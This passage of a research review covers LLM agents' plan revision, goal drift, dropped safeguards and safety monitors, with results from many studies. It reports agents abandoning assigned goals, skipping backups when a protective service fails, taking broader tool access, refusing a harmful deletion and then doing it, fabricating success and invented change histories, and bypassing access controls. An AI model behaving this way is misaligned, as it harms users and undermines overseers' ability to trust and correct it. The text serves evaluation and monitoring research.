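Once the planner accepts a plan, it also commits to the first few steps for a short time. It averages recent values of unstable cost estimates so that brief fluctuations don't change the route. Three events can override the commitment: the predicted risk of the committed steps exceeds a limit, a new observation undermines the plan, or a new plan beats the current one by a larger margin, βΔ, where β is greater than 1.

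For example, suppose the current plan costs 20, with Δ = 1 and β = 3. The planner rejects a new plan that costs 19.6 because the saving is too small. A plan that costs 18.5 saves more than the margin, but the planner can't adopt it until the commitment ends. The planner switches immediately to a plan that costs 16.

*The Irrational Machine* doesn't test these remedies on LLM agents. Its agent uses A\*, a conventional pathfinding algorithm, on a 10 × 10 grid. In the one kind of experiment the paper reports, the agent searched for food, remembered where it had eaten poison, and avoided those places for a long time, in one case taking a route of 12 moves when one of 10 was available. According to the paper, this agent did not churn, so the experiment provides no evidence that the detector or the remedies work, though it does show that an agent can stick firmly to a poor plan.

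An LLM agent rarely has a numerical cost for each plan, so to adapt the detector, an evaluator would have to check whether the agent had received new information, ask a judge whether the new plan was better, and validate those judgements. The changes may also have different causes, since an LLM can write a different plan because of random sampling or a small change in its prompt. LLM agents perform worse when they plan at every step, which is consistent with churn but doesn't show that churn caused the drop.

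The remedies also need changes before a designer uses them for safety. Skipping a backup lowers a plan's estimated cost, so the exception for large savings could let an agent drop a safeguard immediately. Unless the cost estimate includes that risk, the planner should reject plans that lack required safeguards before comparing costs. A new user instruction should also override a commitment, or the remedy for churn will cause under-revision.

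### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) developed the method that later goal drift experiments have used. They published it in *Technical Report* and, in another version, as *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Their agent manages investments for a fictional firm, and each time step represents three months. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks suit this goal and others a competing one, such as maximising profit, so the agent's trades show which goal it is pursuing.

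In one experiment, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the competing goal for 30 quarters. An email might argue that higher profits would help pension funds, but no message directly told the agent to change its goal. While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues found that appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty worked better than blunt demands. A revision that causes drift may therefore come with a reason that looks sensible, so the evaluator has to check whether the goal has changed separately from what triggered the revision.

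In another experiment, the agent had instructions in its system prompt to pursue the competing goal temporarily, as a step towards the assigned one. For example, it might have to maximise profit until the fund held $5 billion and then switch to reducing emissions. The agent had to check the fund's value to recognise when it had met the interim goal.

Arike and colleagues measured two kinds of drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure or an interim goal. Drift through actions is

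baseline share − test share,

where each share is the part of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal. If the baseline agent invests 80% in those stocks and the tested agent invests 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction compares how much of the final portfolio still consists of stocks that suit the interim goal. If that share is 30% in the test and 5% in the baseline, the score is 0.25. Both scores count movement towards the assigned goal as zero.

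The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 20 random seeds. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted under pressure. Their action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was lower emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only the assigned goal significantly reduced the drift.

Switching away from an interim goal was harder, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after an interim phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, some with interim phases of 64 quarters, though it drifted slightly through inaction in the hardest conditions. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores across the models. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought suitable stocks after the switch but sold fewer of the old ones as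 the interim phase got longer.

To find out why longer interim phases led to more drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with filler text of the same length. This usually reduced drift a lot, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random sentences. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that models increasingly copy earlier behaviour as their context fills up.

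Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. An agent that copied the random replies would also fail to use its tools and receive the maximum drift score. The test could therefore measure general breakdown as well as a tendency to keep following an old goal.

These experiments tracked investments, not plan revisions, but they have opposite implications for a revision count:

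| Situation | Agent that follows its instructions | Agent that drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to adopt another goal | Keeps its goal | Changes its goal, perhaps without writing a new plan |
| An interim goal that should end | Changes its goal when the condition is met | Keeps the interim goal |

The four questions won't catch an agent that keeps maximising profit after the fund reaches $5 billion, because there is no revision to classify. The evaluator has to start from the trigger, the quarter when the fund reached its target, and look for the revision that should have followed. If agents copy their earlier behaviour, a long stretch without revisions could also make that revision less likely, because the context contains more examples of the old behaviour.

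### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeats the trading experiments with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both the standard and "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The thinking versions generate reasoning before they respond. The paper also tests GPT-4o-mini for comparison. Each trading experiment used ten random seeds.

The researchers changed the drift score so that it describes the agent's current investments:

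drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments) ÷ total budget.

If 70% of the budget is in stocks that suit the assigned goal and 30% is in stocks that don't, the score is 0.3. Unlike the cumulative action score, this score returns to zero if the agent fully corrects its investments.

During 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. They gave each model the earlier messages and let it continue for ten quarters:

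- Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse.
- The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.
- Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

Taking over after a missed goal switch was harder still. After GPT-4o-mini had completed a 32-quarter interim phase and ten more quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within the next ten quarters. Most of the other models recognised the new goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept stocks they should have sold.

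When a model takes over a plan that has drifted from the goal in the system prompt, it should revise the plan immediately. The conflict between the plan and the system prompt triggers this revision, but an evaluator who looks only for recent events, such as failed tool calls, could mistake it for an unprompted one. An agent that continues the drift may make no revisions at all, so an evaluator who treats fewer revisions as safer would rate it above the agent that corrected the plan.

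The same problem can arise when someone changes the instructions. In another test, the researchers edited the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without sending the agent a new message. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and the thinking version of Claude also showed a strong ability to do so. If the log contained only the original system prompt, correctly switching to the new goal would look like goal drift. The evaluator therefore needs every version of the system prompt and the time of each change.

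The evaluator also needs to compare the written plan with the agent's actions. Arike and colleagues found that drift scores closely matched the goals agents stated at the end of a run. But several models in *Inherited Goal Drift* named the right goal and still failed to pursue it, so stating the goal correctly doesn't show that the plan serves it.

An ambiguous prompt can contribute to apparent goal drift. GPT-5-mini didn't fully return to the profit goal after a takeover when the prompt left unclear whether its budget included stocks it already held. When the prompt made this explicit, the model consistently returned fully to that goal. If the instructions can reasonably be read either way, the evaluator should leave undecided whether the agent's goal drifted.

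Inherited drift also depends on the environment. In a smaller experiment with five random seeds, agents prioritised patients in an emergency room. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while the pressure favoured treating the sickest first. After taking over from a drifting agent under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. The setting was simpler and the simulations differed in length, so the researchers couldn't tell why agents recovered better.

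In this experiment, an agent that prioritised a dying patient without insurance received a higher drift score, because the score measures departure from the assigned goal rather than harm.

### Evidence that never changes the plan

Under-revision can also occur when the goal stays the same but the agent ignores what it learns. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested scientific agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying unknown molecules. For a sample of traces, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the hypotheses, tests and evidence and to mark the connections between them.

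The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces, never updated their beliefs in 71%, and revised a belief after evidence refuted it in 26%. These figures come from a balanced sample of ReAct traces (626, according to the appendix), not from all 25,000 runs. Each figure is the share of traces that contained the pattern, so 68% doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their results.

The figures varied between models:

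| Model | Ignored some evidence | Revised a belief after refutation | Left a contradiction unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 13% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks, yet it had the highest rates of both ignoring evidence and revising after refutation. It also tended to make more tool calls, which gave it more results to ignore and more chances to revise. An evaluator comparing models should therefore divide each model's counts of both behaviors by the number of relevant results it received, just as a revision rate divides revisions by triggers.

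The appendix's text and table conflict. The text gives 88% for ignored evidence in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and 4% and 1%, respectively, for revision after refutation. The table's figures average 64% for ignored evidence and 25% for revision, close to the overall results of 68% and 26%, so the table is probably more reliable. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the automated labels.

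Even if the labels were accurate, not every ignored result would be a case of under-revision. A result may be irrelevant or support the existing plan, and an agent whose first hypothesis was right has no false hypothesis to refute. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces from procedural tasks, such as running a simulation, and in 60% of traces from tasks that required them to test hypotheses. Unresolved contradictions are closer to under-revision, and they appeared in at most 24% of any model's traces.

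In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule. It requested a list of possible structures and received 20, including the correct one, but then guessed structures one by one without using the list to narrow its search. Each new guess might count as a revision, so an agent can have a high revision rate while ignoring the result that should have changed its approach.

Ríos-García and colleagues also had agents continue from part of an earlier failed run. In the tasks of identifying molecules or ions, success fell to 12% or less when the agents took over near the end of that run. This resembles inherited drift, but the failed run may also have used up samples that the new agent needed.

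The trace doesn't always show whether evidence influenced a revision. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a planning agent that moved from hypotheses to tests, gathered evidence, and then proposed more hypotheses or tests without explicitly updating a belief. The new hypotheses may have depended on the evidence, but the agent didn't write down a link between them. If an evaluator can't establish that link from the content of the new plan, they should leave undecided whether the plan responds to the trigger.

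The failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* provide clearer evidence of under-revision. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an earlier run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of searching the staff directory, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although two observations had shown evidence of the mistake. To find cases like this, an evaluator has to sample long stretches without revisions as well as the revisions, and check whether anything the agent saw should have changed its plan.

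## Testing the link between replanning and unsafe actions

A direct test would count plan revisions and unsafe actions in the same runs, while holding the task, scaffold and model fixed or adjusting for them. No published study seems to have done this. Some studies measure unsafe actions after a failure but don't count revisions, while others vary how often an agent replans but only measure task success. These studies are still useful because they often show whether the harm came from a revision, a repetition or a failure to revise.

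### Correlations between revising and breaking rules

*Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) comes closest to a direct test of this link. Language models played strategy games with limited resources, and the researchers measured how often each model submitted a new strategy immediately after negative feedback. Models that did this more often tended to exceed their budgets (a correlation of 0.43) and win less (−0.47). Neither result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.17 and 0.13). These p-values imply that the study compared about 12 models, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with overspending runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8.

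The comparison is also between models, so a weak model could both revise hastily and overspend without the hasty revisions causing the overspending. The paper concludes that precise revisions matter more than frequent ones, and gives the example of o3-mini, which rarely revised after negative feedback and never exceeded its budget. That may be right, but the correlations are too uncertain to establish it. Negative feedback is also a legitimate reason to revise, so a quick revision may be the right response.

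In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations* (2025), by contrast, revisions made plans safer. Agents in a simulation of social life planned one activity for each hour of an evening and night, and revised these plans as the simulation went on. One agent replaced juggling cocktails with clinking glasses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet quickly reduced the number of unsafe activities in its plans, while the much smaller Qwen-VL-2B-Instruct kept many of them until around step 450. No model removed them all. The study tracked unsafe activities over time, not per revision, so it doesn't show whether agents that revised more often became safer.

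### When a protective service fails

The most relevant experiment on unsafe actions is by Ma and colleagues, who broke the services that agents needed to carry out their safeguards. They gave seven GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models 12 tasks involving file changes, uploads or database queries, each with an explicit safeguard, such as copying a file before changing it. Each model attempted each task three times without an injected fault, three with random faults, and three with faults aimed at the protective service, for 756 runs in total.

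An attacker could cause such a fault without changing the agent's instructions. For example, if a file scanner shares a request limit with another application, the attacker could use up the limit through that application. The agent would then have to decide whether to retry, find another scanner, stop or upload the file anyway.

Ma and colleagues determined whether protection had been lost from the files, uploads and database queries themselves, not from what the agents reported. The results for runs that ended normally were:

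| Condition | Protection lost at any point | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No injected fault | 84 of 251 (33.5%) | Not applicable |
| Random faults | 92 of 247 (37.2%) | 9 of 247 (3.6%) |
| Faults in the protective service | 123 of 249 (49.4%) | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |

Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task, so an evaluator who checked only for success would have passed those 39.

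In the runs with a faulty protective service, two thirds of the losses of protection (82 of 123) did not follow a fault, so a monitor that looked only for revisions after a failure would have missed them. GPT-4.1 mini never lost protection after a fault, but it skipped the safeguard from the start in 25 of its 36 runs in this condition, and in those runs it had none to drop when the service failed. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 of its runs.

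With the protective service broken, the post-fault losses occurred in 9.5% of runs that changed files, 17.9% of runs that uploaded files, and 22.2% of runs that queried a database. Task type is another confound to control for.

It's less clear how many of the post-fault losses were plan revisions. In a follow-up study, Ma and colleagues found that every such loss came after the model had seen the failure and written a new response, not from tool calls it had already issued, so the model had a chance to reconsider. If it switched to a direct-upload tool, it revised its plan and dropped a safeguard. But if it moved on to the next step as though the scan had worked, its written plan may not have changed, and a detector that compares versions of the plan would not catch this under-revision.

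Both patterns probably occurred. In one condition of the follow-up, 11 of Qwen Plus's 36 runs encountered the injected failure, and all 11 lost their main protection. The agent carried out the sensitive operation immediately in four of these runs, and inspected something or prepared first in the other seven.

### Whether the amount of replanning was similar

Ma and colleagues don't report how often the agents replanned. If the random and targeted faults produced similar amounts of replanning, the gap between 9 and 41 losses would suggest that what an agent replans matters more than how often it replans. However, they note that part of the gap comes from differences in how many runs met a fault in each condition.

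Unequal exposure to faults could explain nearly all of the difference. Suppose, using invented exposure figures, that 220 of the 249 targeted runs met their fault, but only 50 of the 247 random-fault runs did. Among the runs that met a fault, about 19% of the targeted runs and 18% of the random-fault runs would then have lost protection. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a revision's content from the effect of the number of opportunities to revise.

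The follow-up provides some evidence about repeated opportunities. Ma and colleagues tested four models under nine conditions, for a total of 1,296 runs, and varied how many times the protective service failed. The table shows how many runs out of 36 lost protection after a fault.

| Maximum number of failures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 13 |
| Two | 16 | 10 |
| Three | 20 | 11 |

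DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection more often when the service kept failing. This is consistent with each new attempt to get around a failure carrying some risk, but failures and opportunities to revise increased together, so either could explain the result. Qwen Plus did not lose protection more often with repeated failures. When the service could fail three times, all 11 of its losses came after the first failure, so one bad decision was enough to lose protection.

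Clearer information didn't reliably help either. Runs lost protection at similar rates whether the service reported a failure (43 of 143 runs), an incomplete operation (44 of 143) or an unknown status (48 of 142). In 68 runs, an agent continued with an unprotected operation despite an obvious trigger to replan, a correct negative result from a verification tool.

### Preventing harm without limiting revisions

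Ma and colleagues also built ARGUS, a system that keeps security requirements outside the agent's plan so that replanning can't remove them. Let *O* be the set of requirements that apply to the proposed action, *E* the evidence collected so far, and *s* the current state of the environment. The outstanding requirements are

*U* = {*o* in *O* : *E* does not validly establish *o* in state *s*}.

ARGUS allows the action only if *U* is empty. Suppose an agent has permission to upload a report but the scanner fails. The permission remains valid, so *U* contains only the scan. If another scanner approves the report, *U* becomes empty and the upload can go ahead. If the agent then edits the report, the scan is out of date and returns to *U*.

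An agent can submit a recovery plan for ARGUS to test on a copy of the environment. ARGUS would reject a plan that modifies a file before backing it up. It checks the requirements again just before each real action, in case something has changed since the test.

Ma and colleagues tested four models on the same 12 tasks, with and without faults, in 864 runs. A third of the runs had no enforcement. In another third, enforcement blocked unsafe actions and gave a generic explanation, and in the rest it also gave guidance on how to recover. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the runs without enforcement.

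This result shows that the gate worked in the test environment, but it is little evidence about agents' judgement. Ma and colleagues point out that losses should be zero if a gate correctly controls every sensitive action. That guarantee wouldn't cover actions that bypass the gate, such as calls to tools it doesn't control.

Agents had the same recovery operations available in all three settings. ARGUS therefore prevented harm by checking the effects of their actions, without making them replan less. Its effect on task completion depended on whether it also gave agents guidance. With faults present, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 when it also helped the agent recover. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Being able to test whole plans contributed little to these gains, since ARGUS accepted only 23 recovery plans, of which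 agents carried out 21.

Few other systems help an agent find a safe replacement plan. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when a plan breaks a safety rule, nearly all the enforcement systems it covers either block the action, log it and continue, or end the task. One system replaces the offending tool call with a permitted one, but none writes a new section of the plan that satisfies all the rules and still reaches the goal.

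ARGUS was also tested, using scripted actions instead of an LLM, on plans that became unsafe because permission changed after approval. The original version rejected none of the 112 operations that relied on outdated permission, while a version that checked permission again before each action rejected all of them. An agent could carry out such a plan without revising it.

### Switching to more powerful tools

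An agent can also respond to a failure by using a tool with more access than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three tools with limited access and three with broader access. For example, an agent asked about a calendar event could use a calendar reader or a tool that also opens emails and files. Two language models and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task on its own.

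The researchers made the limited tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error. An agent had up to five turns to retry, switch to another limited tool, or use a broader one. They counted use of the broader tool as excessive if the agent hadn't yet tried every limited tool.

Six of the 11 models used excessive access in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

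GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If all the other runs were still going at each point, the chance of choosing a broader tool next rose from 0.9% to 2.4% and then 6.7%. The last two figures would be higher if some runs had already ended. These results don't establish that revising a plan increases risk, because each switch followed a failure. The risk might depend on how many failures the agent met rather than how many times it changed tools.

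A count of tool changes would also rank some agents in the wrong order. An agent that starts with the broadest tool makes no changes, while a careful agent might make two by trying all three limited tools and never using a broader one.

Choosing an excessively broad tool at the start is therefore a fault in the original plan, while switching to one after a failure is a revision. An agent that retries the same limited tool is repeating an action, which was often safer in this experiment.

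### Constraints missing from a summary

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) shows that unsafe actions can become much more common even without a tool failure to trigger replanning. The agents carried out ordinary tasks in simulated environments, and there was always a safe way to finish. In one task, an agent had to prepare the rollback of a faulty software release but wait for the release owner's approval before carrying it out.

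The researchers varied three factors independently: whether the task was urgent, whether a summary of earlier work omitted the limits on the agent's authority, and whether an unauthorised action was available in the environment. They tested five models on six kinds of task, in 1,200 runs. An action counted as unsafe only if it had a real effect in the simulated environment.

| Limits visible to the agent | Unauthorised action available | Unsafe runs |
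|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0 of 300 |
| Yes | Yes | 28 of 300 (9.3%) |
| No | No | 0 of 300 |
| No | Yes | 165 of 300 (55%) |

Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate of unsafe runs from 49.3% to 60.7% when the limits were missing and an unauthorised action was available.

Ying and colleagues repeated the riskiest combination on ten new kinds of task, and 62% of 250 runs were unsafe. When they restored the missing limits and changed nothing else, none of another 250 runs was unsafe. They then tested summaries directly on four of these tasks. Unsafe actions occurred in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits, but in none of the 100 runs when it kept them.

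The 87% figure shows that the missing information caused most of the harm in this experiment, since the other conditions were the same. It isn't an estimate of how often summaries cause harm in practice, because the researchers removed the limits and chose tasks that had already produced many unsafe actions.

The scaffold, not the agent, made this change. In the rollback task, the agent still had the right goal and may have just continued with what it saw as the next useful step. A detector might record a dropped safeguard or no revision, depending on whether it compared the plans before and after the summary. Ying and colleagues didn't report revision counts.

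### Refusals followed by repeated actions

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports that some agents refused a harmful request and then began to carry it out. The study tested seven models on four tasks, including one in which a user asked the agent to delete a patient's record for fun. When agents went straight from a brief plan to using tools, four of the seven models refused this request in words but used tools anyway. In one trace, the agent refused, read the patient database repeatedly, and finally wrote code to remove the record.

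An agent that refuses to write the code and then writes it has changed its plan, even if it never announced the change, whereas an agent that keeps rereading the same file is only repeating a step.

Yu and colleagues counted an agent as stuck if it made at least three identical tool calls in a row. Three of the four models that refused and then used tools also got stuck on the deletion task. This doesn't show that repetition predicts harm, because the scoring treated *any* tool use on that task as unsafe. Every stuck agent was therefore labeled unsafe, even if it had only read a file.

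The harmless task shows that a model can get stuck without doing anything unsafe. Llama-3.1 calculated a company's average profit and then repeated the calculation until it reached the turn limit. The experiment included only one run per model on each of these tasks, and mostly older models, so we can't use it to estimate how common either pattern is.

### Fabricated success and reported incidents

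Coding agents sometimes respond to failure by pretending to succeed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,794 runs of seven models in three scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. In 26% of the 1,184 failed runs, agents claimed results or completion on the basis of false evidence.

A language model drafted the labels and two people reviewed each complete failed run. They also marked the point after which the agent never recovered, and classified what it mostly did from then on:

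| Main behaviour after that point | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the result | 28% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Gave up | 18% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Fabricated success | 15% | 8 |

The 15% in the table covers only runs where fabrication was the main behaviour. Agents that repair the wrong problem probably revise their plans often, because they keep trying new solutions, while agents that repeat the same approach revise rarely. Fabrication involves a change of goal, from completing the task to making it look complete, and that could take a single revision. Flagging runs with high revision counts might therefore catch runs with many honest but useless repairs and miss a run with a false report.

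In 84% of the runs with fabrication, the fabrication began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover. If plan revisions also build up after that point, they may result from the failure rather than cause it. However, the researchers could identify this point only in hindsight. An agent that starts to fabricate has often stopped trying to recover, so part of the pattern may follow from how they defined the point.

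Agents often revised too little in the failed runs. Agents received visible signs of an error at similar rates in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. These runs differed in task, scaffold and model, so the comparison doesn't prove that responding caused the success.

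Reports from users show that similar problems occur outside benchmarks. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 issues on the public GitHub pages of coding tools and confirmed 547 safety incidents. An incident could have several labels:

| Type of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Broke an instruction or constraint | 221 (40.4%) |
| Deleted or destroyed something | 134 (24.5%) |
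| Bypassed an access control | 100 (18.3%) |
| Claimed to have done something without evidence | 86 (15.7%) |
| Fabricated evidence | 53 (9.7%) |
| Got stuck in a loop | 2 (0.4%) |

In one incident, an agent rewrote part of a data-collection system despite being told to keep the existing design. When the code crashed, the agent invented a history of changes to explain the crash. It later wrote that it "kept trying different fixes without understanding the root cause". This looks like frequent revision followed by deception, although the agent's account of its own behaviour may be inaccurate.

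Most of the reports don't show whether the agent revised its plan, repeated an action or ignored a reason to revise, so an agent that broke an instruction may have done so in its first plan or its tenth. The reports also can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs produced no report. Loops may be rare in this collection because users notice and stop them, or because the researchers excluded bugs that caused no practical harm. The figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often replanning leads to it.

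### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether replanning itself causes unsafe actions, researchers need to control when agents can replan. *PilotRL* (2025) shows that this is possible. Its researchers made an agent update its plan every one, two or five steps, and success fell by 14.96% between the shortest interval and the longest. But they had trained the agent to update its plan at every step, so the longer intervals were unfamiliar, and they measured success, not safety. A safety experiment could work as follows:

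1. Give an agent a task with a clear safeguard. Let it work until a fixed event, such as its first call to a file scanner, and make that call fail.
2. Save the environment and everything the agent has seen at that moment. Start several copies from this point, so that all of them have met the same failure with the same history.
3. Randomly assign each copy to one of three conditions: it can't change its plan, it can change it once, or it can change it whenever it likes. Let every copy retry the failed call, ask for help or stop.
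4. When a copy can't change its plan, ask it to restate the existing one. Otherwise a difference between conditions might come from the extra time and text involved in planning.
5. Repeat the experiment with a failure in an ordinary tool, such as one that formats the report. Make a safe alternative available in both cases.
6. Have a program identify unsafe effects from the environment, without access to the revision count. Have people label the revisions in traces that end just before the sensitive action, so that they can't see the outcome.

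The program should count separate incidents, not every recorded moment of a rule violation. *Alpha* (2026) injected the same faults into a script-controlled and an LLM-controlled robot system. At the highest fault level, a safety monitor recorded 124 violations for each system, but these came from only two continuous incidents per system. An agent that commits one long violation shouldn't count as more dangerous than one that commits several short ones just because the monitor checks often.

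The random assignment would show whether the *opportunity* to replan changes the rate of unsafe actions. If agents free to replan uploaded more unscanned files than agents that must keep their plan, but only when the scanner failed, the danger would come from how they replace a safeguard. If they also took more unsafe actions after the formatting tool failed, replanning might be risky more generally. If agents that couldn't replan took more unsafe actions, the opportunity to replan would be making agents safer.

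A second analysis, limited to the copies that could replan freely, would test whether the revision count helps predict unsafe actions once the task, scaffold and model are known. Researchers would also need to account for the types of revision, such as dropped safeguards, to see whether the count still helps.

Such an experiment is feasible if unsafe actions are fairly common. Ma and colleagues found a post-fault loss rate of 16.5% when the protective service failed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from that rate to 8%, researchers would need about 230 independent runs per condition. If only 2% of runs were unsafe, they would need about 2,300 runs per condition to detect a fall to 1%. Repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent, so the experiment should include many different tasks rather than repeat a few thousands of times.

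## Using revision counts in a monitor

A monitor is software that watches an agent while it runs and raises an alert when something looks wrong. No published study has shown that plan revisions predict unsafe actions, so a team that counts them in a monitor should treat the count as an easy way to choose which runs to examine more closely. The team has to decide what to count, what to compare the count with, when to raise an alert, and what the alert does.

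### From a count to an alert

A monitor works during a run, before the total number of revisions is known, so it needs a count over a recent stretch, such as the last 20 steps. The most useful events to count are unprompted revisions, dropped safeguards, and triggers that the agent has left unanswered for several steps.

The baseline revision count should come from competent runs with the same model and scaffold. For example, in the open-kitchen games from *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, an alert set at ten replans would rarely fire if the agent replanned in response to contradictions, but would fire in almost every game if it replanned in response to partner events.

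The threshold determines how many false alerts the team gets. Suppose 100 of 1,000 competent runs contain at least three unprompted revisions, and ten contain at least five. A threshold of three would flag 10% of competent runs, and a threshold of five would flag 1%. The higher threshold would miss more unsafe runs, but the team can't tell how many more without known unsafe runs to test both thresholds on.

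Even a fairly good alert will mostly be wrong if unsafe runs are rare. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 50 are unsafe. The alert catches 60% of the unsafe runs and fires on 10% of the rest:

- True alerts: 0.60 × 50 = 30
- False alerts: 0.10 × 9,950 = 995
- Share of alerts that are right: 30 ÷ 1,025 ≈ 3%

A flagged run is about six times as likely to be unsafe as an average one. But reviewers would have to read about 34 flagged runs to find each unsafe one, and they would never see the 20 unsafe runs that the alert missed.

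The same alert would be correct much more often in an experiment designed to provoke unsafe actions. Ma and colleagues' agents lost protection at a rate of 16.5% after a fault in the protective service. If runs were unsafe at that rate, 54% of alerts would be correct. The evaluator should therefore recalculate the share of correct alerts using the rate of unsafe runs they expect in actual use.

The share of runs that are unsafe may be very low. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, OpenAI says it monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. These are one company's alerts, so they don't give the true number of unsafe runs. But if only one run in 10,000 were unsafe, fewer than one in a thousand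 alerts in the example would flag a run that was actually unsafe.

### What an alert does

The simplest response is to log the alert. This costs little and gives the team examples to label, but it doesn't prevent anything.

A second, more careful check can remove many false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage system for a coding agent. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each risky action, and a slower classifier reasons about the actions the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user authorised, it also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

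If a second check worked equally well on the 1,025 alerts in the example, it would leave about 27 true alerts and 47 false ones, so 36% of the remaining alerts would be true. This estimate is optimistic because Anthropic tested its classifier on actions, not plan revisions. Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely during a run. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check, a run with 100 independent checks has a 33% chance of at least one.

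People asked to approve an agent's actions often miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. But if reviewers did no better with revision alerts, they would stop only about four of the 30 unsafe runs that the alert caught.

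Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. A request for review should therefore show the old and new plans side by side, with the trigger for the revision and any missing safeguard marked. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so these figures don't prove that they are good at spotting dangerous ones.

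An alert can also pause the agent, and then its timing matters. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models as monitors on 1,139 simulated runs. Each run had a marked turn where the first sign of danger appeared and a later one where continuing would cause irreversible harm. On average, the models interrupted before the first sign in 46.6% of runs and too late in under 1%. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped the agent between the two turns and named the right risk in 40.7% of runs.

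Every run in that test contained a hazard, so the results don't show how often the monitors would stop a safe run. The early interruptions suggest they would do so often. Some were reactions to words such as "transfer". When Sun and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved 115 of its early interruptions to the right period. A model that judges plan revisions could similarly overreact to the word "delete".

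### LivePlan

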